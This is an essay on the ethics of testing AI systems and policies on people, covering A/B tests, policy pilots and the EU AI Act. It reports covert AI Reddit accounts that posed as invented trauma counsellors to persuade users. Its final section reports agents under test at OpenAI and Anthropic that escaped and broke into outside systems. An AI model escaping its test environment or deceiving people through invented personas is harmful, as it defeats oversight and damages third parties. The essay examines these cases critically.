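Van de Poel intends these conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and accepts that stronger moral reasons can override any of them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) points out that this leaves it unclear whether any condition is essential. According to the same article, developers of digital products probably would not adopt the framework without a major cultural and political shift. Apple could launch the iPhone without the years of trials that a new cancer drug would have needed.

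The trial of frank replies does fairly well on containment. The makers can limit it to a few thousand people, use a blocker to stop the worst harms, and end it as soon as something looks wrong. But they can't contain what people do with the advice, and some of the consequences will fall on their relatives and employees.

Reversibility is harder. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but no company can give a user back the job she resigned from. The company could compensate people instead, but it may be impossible to tell whom to compensate. If 60 of the 5,000 people who got frank replies later suffered a serious loss, compared with 40 of the 5,000 who got reassuring ones, the frank replies probably caused about 20 of the losses, but nobody could say which. Since 20 is a third of 60, the company could still pay each of the 60 a third of what they lost. The trial could therefore meet this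 condition if the makers followed up with everyone and set the money aside.

A secret trial meets none of van de Poel's conditions for respecting autonomy, even though they don't require every individual's consent. The woman doesn't know about the trial, so she can't withdraw from it. She has had no say in its design, and no democratic body has approved it.

The experiment is only partly fair. Random assignment gives everyone who asks the same chance of getting the worse reply. But the people who ask a chatbot about a lease probably include many who can't afford an accountant, and most of the benefit will go to later users. The makers could make the experiment fairer by offering every participant a free hour with a human adviser before they sign anything. However, this would make the two groups' results more alike, so the effect of frankness would be harder to detect.

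### When no person designs the trial

These conditions all assume that someone can describe the experiment in advance. Bird and colleagues worried about systems that choose their own experiments, especially in services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They were concerned, among other things, that some common ways of reducing risk might not work on such systems. In their slides, they turn the Belmont principles into three tasks: protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them, and distributing that risk fairly.

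All three get harder when no person designs each trial. An ethics board normally reads a plan that sets out who will take part and what will happen to them. An assistant that decides in each conversation whether to try something new has only a rule for generating trials, and it may generate thousands a day that no employee has described. A consent form can't describe them either. The board could instead review the rule, along with limits on which topics the assistant may experiment on and how many experimental replies one person may get.

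The risk can also fall unfairly on some groups without anyone intending it. Many exploration rules favour the options whose estimates are most uncertain, and a system usually has the least data on small groups. If the assistant has sent 10,000 frank replies to people with steady jobs and 100 to people on benefits, the standard error of its approval estimate is at most half a percentage point for the first group and up to five points for the second. Such a rule will then experiment much more per person on the second group. People on benefits would also gain the most from better knowledge about people like them, but only if the experiments stopped once the assistant had learned enough.

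Automation can also reduce harm. Much automated exploration uses *bandit algorithms*, which choose repeatedly between options whose rewards they don't know, like a gambler facing several slot machines. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), such problems were first studied in order to design more ethical medical trials, which would produce useful data with less harm to patients. An ordinary trial that splits 10,000 conversations evenly between two replies uses the worse reply in 5,000 of them. An algorithm that splits the first 1,000 evenly, correctly identifies the better reply and then uses it in 95 per cent of the rest uses the worse one in only 950.

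But such an algorithm reduces only the harm it measures. If it measures harm by counting thumbs-downs, it could protect people from bad news but not from losing their savings. Van de Poel's demand for clear responsibility matters most here. Since no employee chose the individual trials, the company should name an employee who is responsible for the rule that produced them.

### Two experiments that caused an outcry

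For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It left out some of their friends' posts containing positive words for one group, and some containing negative words for another. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who had seen fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, a change of at most about one word in a thousand.

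The researchers published the result in 2014 and treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The public was furious, and the journal printed an expression of concern about the lack of real consent and the lack of a chance to opt out. In Facebook's defence, the average effect was tiny. But Facebook had not asked users whether they were already depressed, and the average can't show how the experiment affected those who were.

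The second case involved AI and more deception. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The forum's users were not told that the accounts were AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit's moderators later released, which 33 accounts had posted in 1,515 discussions.

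The researchers compared three kinds of comment. The first was generic. For the second, a language model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, and the system tailored its argument to them. The third came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had changed minds in the forum before. For each post, the system wrote sixteen replies, used a language model to pick the best, and posted it after a random delay. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, the software posed as an invented person, such as a trauma counsellor or a survivor, in 43 per cent of the comments. The researchers had also instructed at least some of the agents to disregard ethics.

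The researchers told the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the public on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the principal investigator received a formal warning, and the preprint disappeared from public view.

The forum's users had agreed to hear arguments from other people, not from invented survivors built around guesses about the users' own lives. Supporters of such a study could reasonably say that people come to the forum to have their views challenged, and that the danger of covert AI persuasion is worth understanding before someone uses it to sway an election. But at least part of that danger could be studied without deceiving the forum's users. Jaidka and Ahmed mention an earlier randomised trial in which participants who debated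 a language model that had personal information about them changed their minds more than those who debated people. That trial can't show how persuasion works in a real forum, but the researchers should have considered it before deciding how much deception was justified to answer the remaining question.

The public also got little in return. The released comments aren't labeled with the method that produced them, so outsiders can't compare the three methods. The experiment was possible only because it was secret, and the reaction to it then helped keep the results from the people it had put at risk.

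### Releasing it untested is also a risk

Some critics think the whole public is already part of an experiment. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the data governance scholar Linnet Taylor contrasts the rules that followed Nuremberg and Tuskegee with the technology industry's habit of releasing software in "continual beta" and watching what people do with it. Her examples include tests of biometric payment systems in refugee camps and a programme in which mobile companies offered their African customers to firms that wanted to test financial products. Taylor considers generative AI an extreme case, with no formal mechanism for weighing its harms beforehand. She objects to rules that make individuals responsible for using AI safely when they are the subjects of the experiment, and wants regulators to widen their definition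 of experimentation to include this kind of testing.

Her argument about power is strong. People in a refugee camp can't easily refuse a payment system, and many office workers can't avoid AI that their employer has built into everything. Companies review their own products, but a company that profits from a release is not an independent reviewer.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer draws a different lesson from much the same observation. If releasing a product is already an experiment, it is usually a bad one, because everyone gets the new version and nobody remains for comparison. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015), she argued that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing a single version on everyone by intuition. The people in the test are no worse off than if the company had chosen their version for all its users. They didn't consent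 to the test, but they wouldn't have consented to the universal release either.

Meyer and colleagues describe how the education company Pearson drew criticism for testing encouraging messages in its software on students who did not know about the test. Some students saw one of two kinds of message and others saw none. Nobody had complained about the old software, which had no messages, and probably few would have complained if Pearson had added them for everyone. Yet the test showed that students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. A company that skipped the test to avoid a scandal, and added the messages on instinct, might have made the software worse for every student.

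This is a strong argument against treating a test as more suspect than launching without one. It holds when it would be acceptable to give everyone either version and nobody has good reason to think one is worse. The company must also measure something that matters and act on the results. The A/B test of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did not meet that condition and protected nobody.

The argument is weaker for the assistant's makers. Without the trial, the assistant would keep reassuring everyone, so by the makers' own estimate the trial leaves the people who get frank replies worse off. Meyer's comparison would help the makers' case if they had already decided to change the assistant and were choosing between changing it for everyone and for a few people first.

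### Do people object to the test or to what it tests?

Meyer and colleagues also tried to show that many objections to experiments are inconsistent. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, they described somebody who introduced one policy, introduced another, or ran a randomised test of the two. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. On a scale from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, people rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges at 3.93, putting them on posters at 4.35, and testing badges against posters at only 2.74.

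In four of the experiments, the researchers also analysed people's reasons. About 18 per cent of those who read about a test complained that nobody had consented or been told. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although nobody had consented to the policy either. Health workers disliked the tests about as much as the public did.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that such ratings can arise even if nobody minds experiments. If 30 per cent of guests can't digest dairy and another 30 per cent are allergic to peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each a problem for 30 per cent, but a plan to assign them at random is a problem for 60 per cent. They argued that an experiment should therefore be compared with whichever policy each person likes least. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option,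 so the critics estimated this by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven of nine scenarios they reanalysed, experiments scored 3.48 on average and the least-liked policy 3.44. They thought the other two scenarios, about hospital infections and blood-pressure drugs, were flawed. For example, only the director who ran the test seemed to be withholding a possibly life-saving reminder for no reason.

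*Critical Condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, reports six studies in which people accepted a corporate experiment whenever they accepted every policy being tested, even if the experiment involved deception and lacked consent. On this account, when the dating site OkCupid experimented by lying to some users about how well they matched, people were angry about the lie, and would also have been angry if the site had lied to every user.

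In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues, including Meyer, had 1,955 people rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test below their own least favourite policy. Nearly a quarter objected to the test but to neither policy. However, 37 per cent ranked the test best of the three options, so the public is more divided than hostile.

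Mazar and colleagues later replicated the original finding, but they did not find a general aversion to experiments when they changed the scenarios in six further studies, and concluded that the effect was not robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) objected that Mazar's team had changed too many things at once to show why the effect had disappeared, and that it still appeared on some measures. Most likely, some people do dislike experiments as such in some settings, and objectionable policies explain much of the remaining aversion.

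None of this settles what is *right*, since people can accept a deceptive experiment that they ought to reject. But the critics' advice to look at the worst policy in an experiment is useful for the café assistant, where the worst policy may be the one already in use. If it is wrong to reassure a woman about her café and leave out the rent, the company should stop doing it, and testing it against frankness would only prolong it for half the users. A more defensible trial would compare two replies that both mention the rent, one opening with it and the other with what is good about the plan. Neither reply would hide what she most needs to know, but the makers would have to decide by argument that she is entitled to hear about the rent, and the trial would answer a smaller question than the one they started with.

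### Terms of service and people who never signed

Most companies could cite their terms of service as evidence of consent, since the terms may say that the company uses people's data to test and improve the product. Facebook's researchers made a similar argument. But agreeing to such terms is a poor substitute for informed consent, because few people read them, and those who do can't learn from them that an AI's answer about their savings may depend on a random number.

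However, asking for full consent to every change would be excessive. Meyer and colleagues note that even in medicine, law and ethics don't always require full consent for trials that compare accepted treatments at minimal risk. A sensible rule would let general terms cover a test if the company could decently give any of the versions to everyone, and if a bad result would be minor and easy to correct. Under this rule, the assistant could vary how bluntly it criticises a poem or a cover letter.

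The company should ask people's permission before it experiments with advice about a lease, a marriage or a course of medicine, because one answer can change someone's life. It could offer three settings, *frank*, *gentle* and *vary it so that we can learn*, and randomise only the people who choose the last. They would know that they were in a trial, but not which kind of reply they had received. The company would still not learn how frankness affects people who have never thought about it, except in the small matters that the general terms cover. It should accept that loss, because however valuable the knowledge would be, the company has no right to get it by risking the savings of someone who hasn't agreed.

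People other than the user can't choose a setting. If the woman's husband has put his money into the café, he shares the risk of the trial even though he may never have opened the app. Readers of those 1,515 Reddit discussions were in a similar position, since they could come across the comments without ever having posted. Martin and Schinzinger proposed getting consent from a representative group, but van de Poel finds it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, any member can veto the trial. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still consent.

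The lack of the husband's consent shouldn't rule out the trial. His wife could ask a blunt friend or a kind one about the café without his permission, even though he would have to live with the result. But a friend doesn't give thousands of couples different advice to compare what happens to them. A company that does so should count the partners' losses when it judges the replies, and give the partners' representatives the results as they come in and the power to stop the trial. It should also leave out conversations in which someone other than the user could suffer grave harm, such as a parent's question about whether to stop a child's medicine, even if the parent has chosen to let the answers vary.

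## What do policy pilots show about testing values on a population?

A *policy pilot* is a limited trial of a public policy before a decision on general adoption. An employment office would be running one if it tried the frank assistant in half its districts and the reassuring assistant in the rest, then chose one of the two for everybody. People on benefits would find such a trial harder to avoid than a company's customers would. Governments have run many pilots, mostly without AI, and some raised disputes about values that the results could not settle.

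In 2010 New York City tested Homebase, a programme that helps households at risk of losing their homes with things like rent arrears and legal referrals. Douglas MacKay's *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018) describes the test, which was a randomised controlled trial (RCT). All 415 households in the trial consented, and 208 of them were chosen at random to get help. Someone who declines a product test can usually keep the product, but a household that refused to join this trial could not get help from Homebase while the trial was enrolling people.

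The city also had the authority, which companies lack, to decide who qualifies for public help. It chose to measure how many households used shelters and whether the savings on shelters covered the programme's cost. A city has good reason to want both figures, but neither distinguishes a family sleeping on a cousin's floor from a family still in its own flat. A company's ratings also reflect a view of what matters, but a customer who disagrees with that view can leave.

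### When may a government assign people by lottery?

Doctors who run trials owe their patients good treatment, while social scientists have no such duty to the people they study. MacKay argues that governments do have one, because justice requires them to provide things like schooling, safety and health care. In his view, people are entitled to the most effective policy, on present evidence, that respects their rights and that the government could sustain if it raised and spent money justly. His principle of *policy equipoise* allows a government to assign people at random when experts reasonably disagree about whether any option in the trial is better or worse than that policy.

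MacKay first presented this as a requirement, but *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (MacKay 2020) treats it as one of several sufficient grounds. Scarcity is another. When Mexico introduced Progresa, which paid poor mothers whose children attended school, it chose 314 of 495 poor localities at random to start in 1998, and the other 181 waited until 2000. A lottery was a fair way to decide who went first if the government could not have reached all 495 sooner, the localities had equally strong claims, and nobody waited longer for the sake of the trial. Scarcity might also justify the Homebase lottery, since the program already turned away about 1,500 households a year for lack of money, but not if some households in the lottery needed the help much more than others.

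MacKay rules out testing a poor substitute on people when the government could give them what it owes them. In his example, North Carolina has chosen not to extend public health insurance to more of its poor residents, although it could afford to. He argues that the state must not then randomly assign uninsured people to minimal coverage or none. The trial would leave them no worse off, but only because the state had already failed them. His first response to the complaint that his rules might prevent valuable research is "tough", though he allows that a large enough benefit could sometimes outweigh a minor unfairness.

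Options are hard to compare when one is better in one way and possibly worse in another. In *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, MacKay discusses a trial in Zambia that gave poor households with a young child about $12 a month and made others wait. The researchers already knew that cash improved food security and school enrolment, but not whether it improved children's health. If an option must be better on *every* outcome to count as better, experts were in equipoise, but researchers could then always create equipoise by adding another uncertain outcome. MacKay rejects that test and would instead compare the total value of the outcomes that experts can reasonably expect, weighing each by its size and importance. By that standard, the cash was plainly better than nothing, and only scarcity could justify choosing recipients by lottery.

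This is a sensible repair, but it means that nobody can declare equipoise before deciding how much each outcome matters. Suppose frank advice is known to prevent five failed businesses for every 100 claimants, but also to deter two people who would have succeeded. The two versions of the assistant are equally good if a success matters two and a half times as much as a failure. People who agree on these facts should still prefer reassurance if they give success more weight than that, and frankness if they give it less. MacKay suggests setting the weights by consulting political philosophy, the people affected and public deliberation, and he accepts that each has weaknesses. His principle is therefore most useful when people agree on what a policy is for but disagree about what works.

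### When may it go ahead without consent?

The Canadian province of Ontario asked people for consent before testing a guaranteed income on them, though it could have introduced the same income by law without asking anyone individually. MacKay and Chakrabarti begin *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent* by asking why the test needed permission.

They think a public body often doesn't need consent to experiment, because consent protects the parts of life that are a person's own to decide, and no one has a personal veto over welfare law. The body may go ahead without consent if it has a right to rule over that area of policy and can collect the data without invading anyone's rights. They add that actual regulations should allow this only when getting consent is impracticable, because it would cost too much or spoil the results. The extra condition is there because real officials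 make mistakes, and consent gives people some further protection.

In 1985 Tennessee began assigning young pupils at random to small or regular classes in 79 schools, without asking their parents. MacKay and Chakrabarti find this acceptable, since the legislature had authority over class sizes and the schools already collected the data. They are much less sure about a 1997 trial in Pakistan that sprayed insecticide inside homes. Village elders agreed to it, but householders had no say, and a government's authority may not extend inside people's homes. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a body without the power to enact a policy probably cannot test it either, unless a body with that power has authorised the test.

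A critic could reply that making a law and running a pilot are different uses of power. A law usually covers enough people for its opponents to organise and vote against it. A pilot may affect only a few thousand people picked at random, and MacKay himself observes that most policy trials enrol disadvantaged people, whose political voice is often weak. If a government's right to rule depends partly on people's political rights, that right is in doubt for the people it most often experiments on. MacKay and Chakrabarti would answer that consent is not the only safeguard, because a pilot also requires policy equipoise and a risk assessment. That answer is good for class sizes but weaker for a pilot of frankness, where experts cannot establish equipoise without first taking a side on the value in dispute.

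### A fair algorithm in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build a fair algorithm for screening welfare applications. Biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the national search for benefit fraud, according to the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city's model, Smart Check, took over a first screening that staff had done by hand. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, staff looked for applications with mistakes and passed worrying ones to an investigator, and the model was meant to reproduce that judgement.

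The city consulted widely, assessed the system's impact beforehand and restricted the model to 15 factors that it did not consider sensitive. It wanted unjustified flags to affect different groups equally. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the model was at first biased against migrants and men. The developers gave some of the training data more weight to correct this, but the model was later biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The city tried the model on real applicants and then dropped it. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives September 2023 as the end date. The full story was not published until June 2025, in an investigation republished as Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

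The pilot did useful work, because it showed that a model adjusted to look fair on old data could be unfair to new people. Stopping it was the right response. But it could not show that the city had picked the right definition of fairness, as a made-up example makes clear. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants. In the first, 100 applications have something wrong with them, and in the second, 50 do. A model catches 80 per cent of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones:

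| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Sound applications flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 53% | 70% |

It seems fair that an honest applicant runs the same risk of being flagged in either group. But investigators who act on a flag will be wrong much more often about the second group, and that seems unfair. Changing the model so that flags are wrong equally often in both groups would generally make the risk to honest applicants unequal. More applicants would make the city's figures more precise, but the city would still have to choose which measure to care about.

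Some people objected to the plan before any of this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for almost two years, was shocked to learn that an algorithm would assess every application (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*). Many people on benefits may agree with him. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which offering a right of appeal raised trust in such systems only slightly, and those affected remained fundamentally opposed. This kind of objection would apply even to a model with no measurable bias, so measuring bias in a pilot cannot resolve it.

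### Cash for jobseekers in Jordan

The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, tested three kinds of help for Syrian refugees and local jobseekers in Jordan: a small cash grant, information and psychological support. Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, used an algorithm to assign them. It resembled the bandit algorithms of the previous section, in that it shifted people towards whatever seemed to work for others like them. Pure bandit algorithms can almost abandon an option that starts badly. The researchers' "tempered" version keeps every option in use by assigning option *d* with probability

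$$p_d=(1-\gamma)\,q_d+\frac{\gamma}{k},$$

where *q<sub>d</sub>* is the current probability that the option is best, *k* is the number of options and γ is the share of assignments that ignore the evidence so far. With four options, including no help, and γ at 0.2, an option with only a 2 per cent chance of being best would still go to 6.6 per cent of people.

Caria and colleagues found that the three kinds of help had little immediate effect on employment. Targeting them raised employment by one percentage point, or 20 per cent, which implies that about one person in 20 would have had a job without targeting. But after four months, cash had a sizeable effect on Syrians' employment and earnings.

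The early employment results missed the later benefit of cash. An algorithm can learn only from results that arrive while it is still assigning people, and at that stage cash looked nearly useless. If the algorithm had aimed only to raise early employment, it could have steered refugees away from the help that later did most for them. The researchers found the later benefit because enough people had received cash anyway and the researchers followed up with them. Early results could easily miss the benefits of frank advice in the same way.

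Even the later figures don't settle which outcomes matter most. Employment and earnings are reasonable aims for a jobs programme, but a refugee might care more about being able to refuse a dangerous job, and a programme that measures success by employment would count that refusal as a failure.

### Disconnected water in Nairobi

The third case caused the most anger. In *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements*, Coville, Galiani and colleagues (2020) worked with the city's water company to test two ways of collecting unpaid bills. In one, staff visited customers to encourage them to pay. In the other, the company sent notices threatening disconnection, then disconnected customers who still did not pay. The researchers found that the visits had no effect, while enforcement significantly increased payment.

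Landlords owed the debts for water that their tenants used. Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics* reports that the company cut off 97 of the 299 compounds selected for enforcement, nearly a third, and that some stayed disconnected for up to nine months. MacKay's *Enforcing Payment for Water Services* explains that critics argued the residents had a moral claim to water. They also thought the study's benefits were vague and its risks real. Tenants had not agreed to bear those risks and could not avoid them by paying their rent on time.

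Three of the researchers replied that the company had asked the World Bank for help collecting payments and already planned more disconnections in these settlements. Peoples Dispatch's *Dubious Nairobi shack study sparks controversy* found it unclear whether the company would have cut off many people without the study. If the same number of compounds would have lost their water anyway, the trial mainly determined which ones, and produced some knowledge from harm it did not cause. If fewer would have, some families went without water because of the experiment.

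A water company that cannot collect its bills will struggle to maintain its pipes or lay new ones, which is a case for enforcement. But the critics questioned whether a public utility may deprive poor tenants of water to put pressure on their landlords. They did not dispute that people pay more under threat of disconnection, and a rise in payments is no evidence about whether cutting off tenants is acceptable. The dispute arose even though ethics boards at the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) and at Maseno University had both overseen the study, according to IPA's *IRB Statement on Nairobi Water* (2020).

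Applying MacKay's rules would at least have meant asking in advance what water service these residents were owed, which was the right question. If they were owed a supply whether or not the landlord paid, a body able to provide it should not have tested removing it. A body unable to provide it could still compare policies that fell short of what residents were owed, but only if nobody in the trial could expect to be worse off than outside it.

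### Good results that do not last

Even if a pilot harms nobody and the frank assistant does well, the employment office could be wrong to adopt it everywhere. The best measured evidence comes from China, which has tested policies locally on an enormous scale since 1980. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, found that local politicians put more effort into the experiments than anyone did when the policies went national, and that the central government did not fully allow for such distortions when it assessed the results. The sites were also unrepresentative, since more than 80 per cent of the experiments took place in economically favourable places, whereas random selection would have put closer to half of them there.

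These biases can add up. Suppose frank advice keeps 10 more claimants in 100 out of debt in rich districts, where a claimant who gives up on a café can find a job, and 2 more in poor ones. If half of all districts are rich, the true average is 6, but a pilot with four-fifths of its districts in rich areas will show 8.4. If keen local staff, who know that head office is watching, help another 3 people in 100, the pilot will show 11.4, nearly twice the true average.

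An unrepresentative site can also mislead people about the value itself. In a rich district, a woman whose café fails may have relatives who can help, and may say a year later that she is glad she tried. The office could conclude that people value the attempt more than their savings, and apply that conclusion in a poor district where the same failure means losing a home.

Time limits cause a different problem. Ontario planned its guaranteed income as a three-year pilot. A person who knows her income will stop in three years has good reason to keep her job, even if she would leave it to retrain under a permanent scheme. Such a pilot shows what people do with temporary security, which may be a poor guide to what they would do with permanent security or how much they would value it.

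Other effects appear only when nearly everyone takes part. Picchio's *What Role Should Equipoise Play in Experimental Development Economics?* discusses a Kenyan trial in which clinics offered pregnant women insecticide-treated bed nets at different prices, and more women took and used the nets when they were free. Bed nets also protect neighbours who have none, so a small trial that counts only the users will understate the benefit of covering a whole region. A small trial of an AI assistant's advice about opening cafés could instead overstate the benefit. Frightening off one person in a town changes nothing for the others, but if the assistant frightens off half of those planning a café, the rest will face less competition, and some of the people it discouraged would have done well. National programmes also differ from small trials in practical ways, so a discussion by 3ie, which supports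 evaluations of development programmes, distinguishes trials under ideal conditions from trials under ordinary ones.

Finally, people may behave differently because they know that someone is studying them. A claimant might praise whichever advice she received because the office asking the question also pays her benefits. One American pilot avoided much of this by not asking for consent. It gave 7,500 households on food aid an extra 30 cents for every dollar they spent on certain fruit and vegetables, and notified them as it would have for an ordinary change in the rules. Four to six months after they joined, only 62 per cent said they had heard of the scheme. That made the pilot realistic, since many people ignore official letters. It also shows how asking for consent can make a trial less accurate, because the pilot would then have tested an opt-in offer on only people who had read about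 it and agreed.

### What carries over to a company

The warnings about evidence from policy pilots apply almost unchanged to an AI company. The enthusiasts who sign up for early versions are like favourable pilot sites, and engineers give a test extra attention by reading every complaint, then move to another project after the release. The company can instead draw its sample from everyone willing to take part, not just its keenest users, and have its ordinary support team run the test. It can also copy the Jordan trial by keeping some people on each version even when early results favour one, so that it can still survey users of every version a year later. It should do this only with versions it could decently give to anyone.

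MacKay and Chakrabarti's argument about consent does not carry over to companies, because it depends on a right to rule. A company does not gain that right by having 500 million users, who did not elect its directors and cannot vote them out. Picchio argues that governments owe their citizens special duties because they have the power to coerce them, which private organisations generally lack. A company may therefore owe the café owner less than the state does, since justice does not require it to provide business advice at all. But owing her less does not give the company authority to impose a risky test on her.

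Scarcity rarely justifies a company's experiment either. Mexico could plausibly say it lacked the means to reach every village at once, but an extra copy of the frank assistant costs very little. A company could fairly use a lottery to ration an hour with a human debt adviser, but it would need another reason to withhold the frank version from half its users.

A public office that buys the assistant keeps its duties to citizens. Picchio argues that officials who help with a privately funded experiment must still give citizens the treatment their government owes them. In the employment office's pilot, this would mean that a claimant could refuse the assistant and see a human adviser instead, without losing her benefits.

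## Who may authorise a test, and may an AI do so itself?

A right to refuse the assistant protects people better if someone other than the assistant's maker has to approve the trial. In the European Union, the AI Act makes public authorities responsible for approving trials of certain systems. In the United States, no public body is responsible for approving most of the tests that companies run on their own users.

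### What the EU AI Act allows

The Act provides two supervised ways to try a system on people before it reaches the market. One is a *regulatory sandbox*, under Articles 57 to 59. A developer and a public authority agree on a plan, which can include tests on real people, and the authority supervises the work for a limited time. A developer that follows the plan in good faith is not fined under the Act but remains liable for any damage. This is close to the leniency that Popper and Hänni wanted for moral pioneers, except that the victims keep their claim to compensation.

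The other way is *testing in real-world conditions* outside a sandbox. Under AI Act Explorer's *Article 60*, the developer must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to another six if it explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and after a serious incident the developer must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test.

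The developer also needs each subject's informed consent before the test. Under *Article 61*, it must tell subjects that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, and how to ask it to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. The only exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. Even then, the test must have no negative effect on the subjects, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

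These rules are stricter than those of MacKay and Chakrabarti, who would often let a government test a policy without anyone's consent. Article 60 covers systems like Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications. A city that wanted to test such a model before putting it into service would need the applicants' consent, even though it has the authority to decide how to screen them.

Article 60 also requires that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". This condition works well for a refused benefit, because an official can overturn the refusal. Its meaning for advice is less clear. The woman with the café can disregard a reply until she acts on it, but nobody can reverse the lease she signs afterwards. Read literally, the condition would allow almost any advice, since people are free to ignore it. If its purpose is to prevent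 permanent damage from a test, advice about a lease should probably fail it.

The time limit would also be awkward, because the makers would have to stop sending experimental replies after a few months and keep in touch with people until they knew how the cafés had done.

### Why a chatbot usually falls outside these rules

The makers probably wouldn't have to meet any of these conditions, because Article 60 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the areas originally covered, which include biometrics, education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so an assistant that decided who qualified for unemployment benefit would be high-risk, but a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about her job.

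The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, widened the rules without changing this. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 60 now also covers high-risk AI in some products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft, if they first adopt a framework to protect people. These extensions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, and gave countries until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

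It also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open a sandbox for systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on, which includes most of the big chatbots. But the AI Office doesn't have to open one, small companies would have priority, and no chatbot company would have to join.

Article 60 also would not cover a typical A/B test because it applies to tests that developers run *before* a system goes on the market, partly to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company that sends frank replies to half its existing users is changing a product it already sells. Other law still applies, including data protection rules and the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, but none of it requires the company to get approval before running such a trial. European law therefore gives people a right to refuse to take part in a test of recruitment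 software, but not in one that randomly makes their chatbot frank or reassuring about their savings.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The Act also exempts any research, testing or development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except real-world testing (Article 2(8), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25* explains that the exemption is meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

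Lawmakers were presumably thinking of work that stays in the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got out and broke into other organisations' systems, and lawyers began to argue about whether the exemption covered these agents. The AI Office asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

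Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), recounted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reports opposing positions on whether the EU's AI Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it could once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

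The Commission took a broader view. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that companies with advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a large training run until they retire the model. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there is no consensus on this. The Act regulates products, so its main concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service, and neither has happened in the ordinary sense when a model escapes from a test.

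It would be strange for the exemption to protect a company whose test damaged the computers of someone outside the research. But the exception for real-world testing fits this case poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to escape. The Commission's better argument is probably that the duty to assess risks begins before release, so an escape is evidence that the company failed to assess them earlier. Bloomberg's sources described the case in roughly those terms.

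The Act may also apply when a company's own staff use an unreleased model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, though it sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

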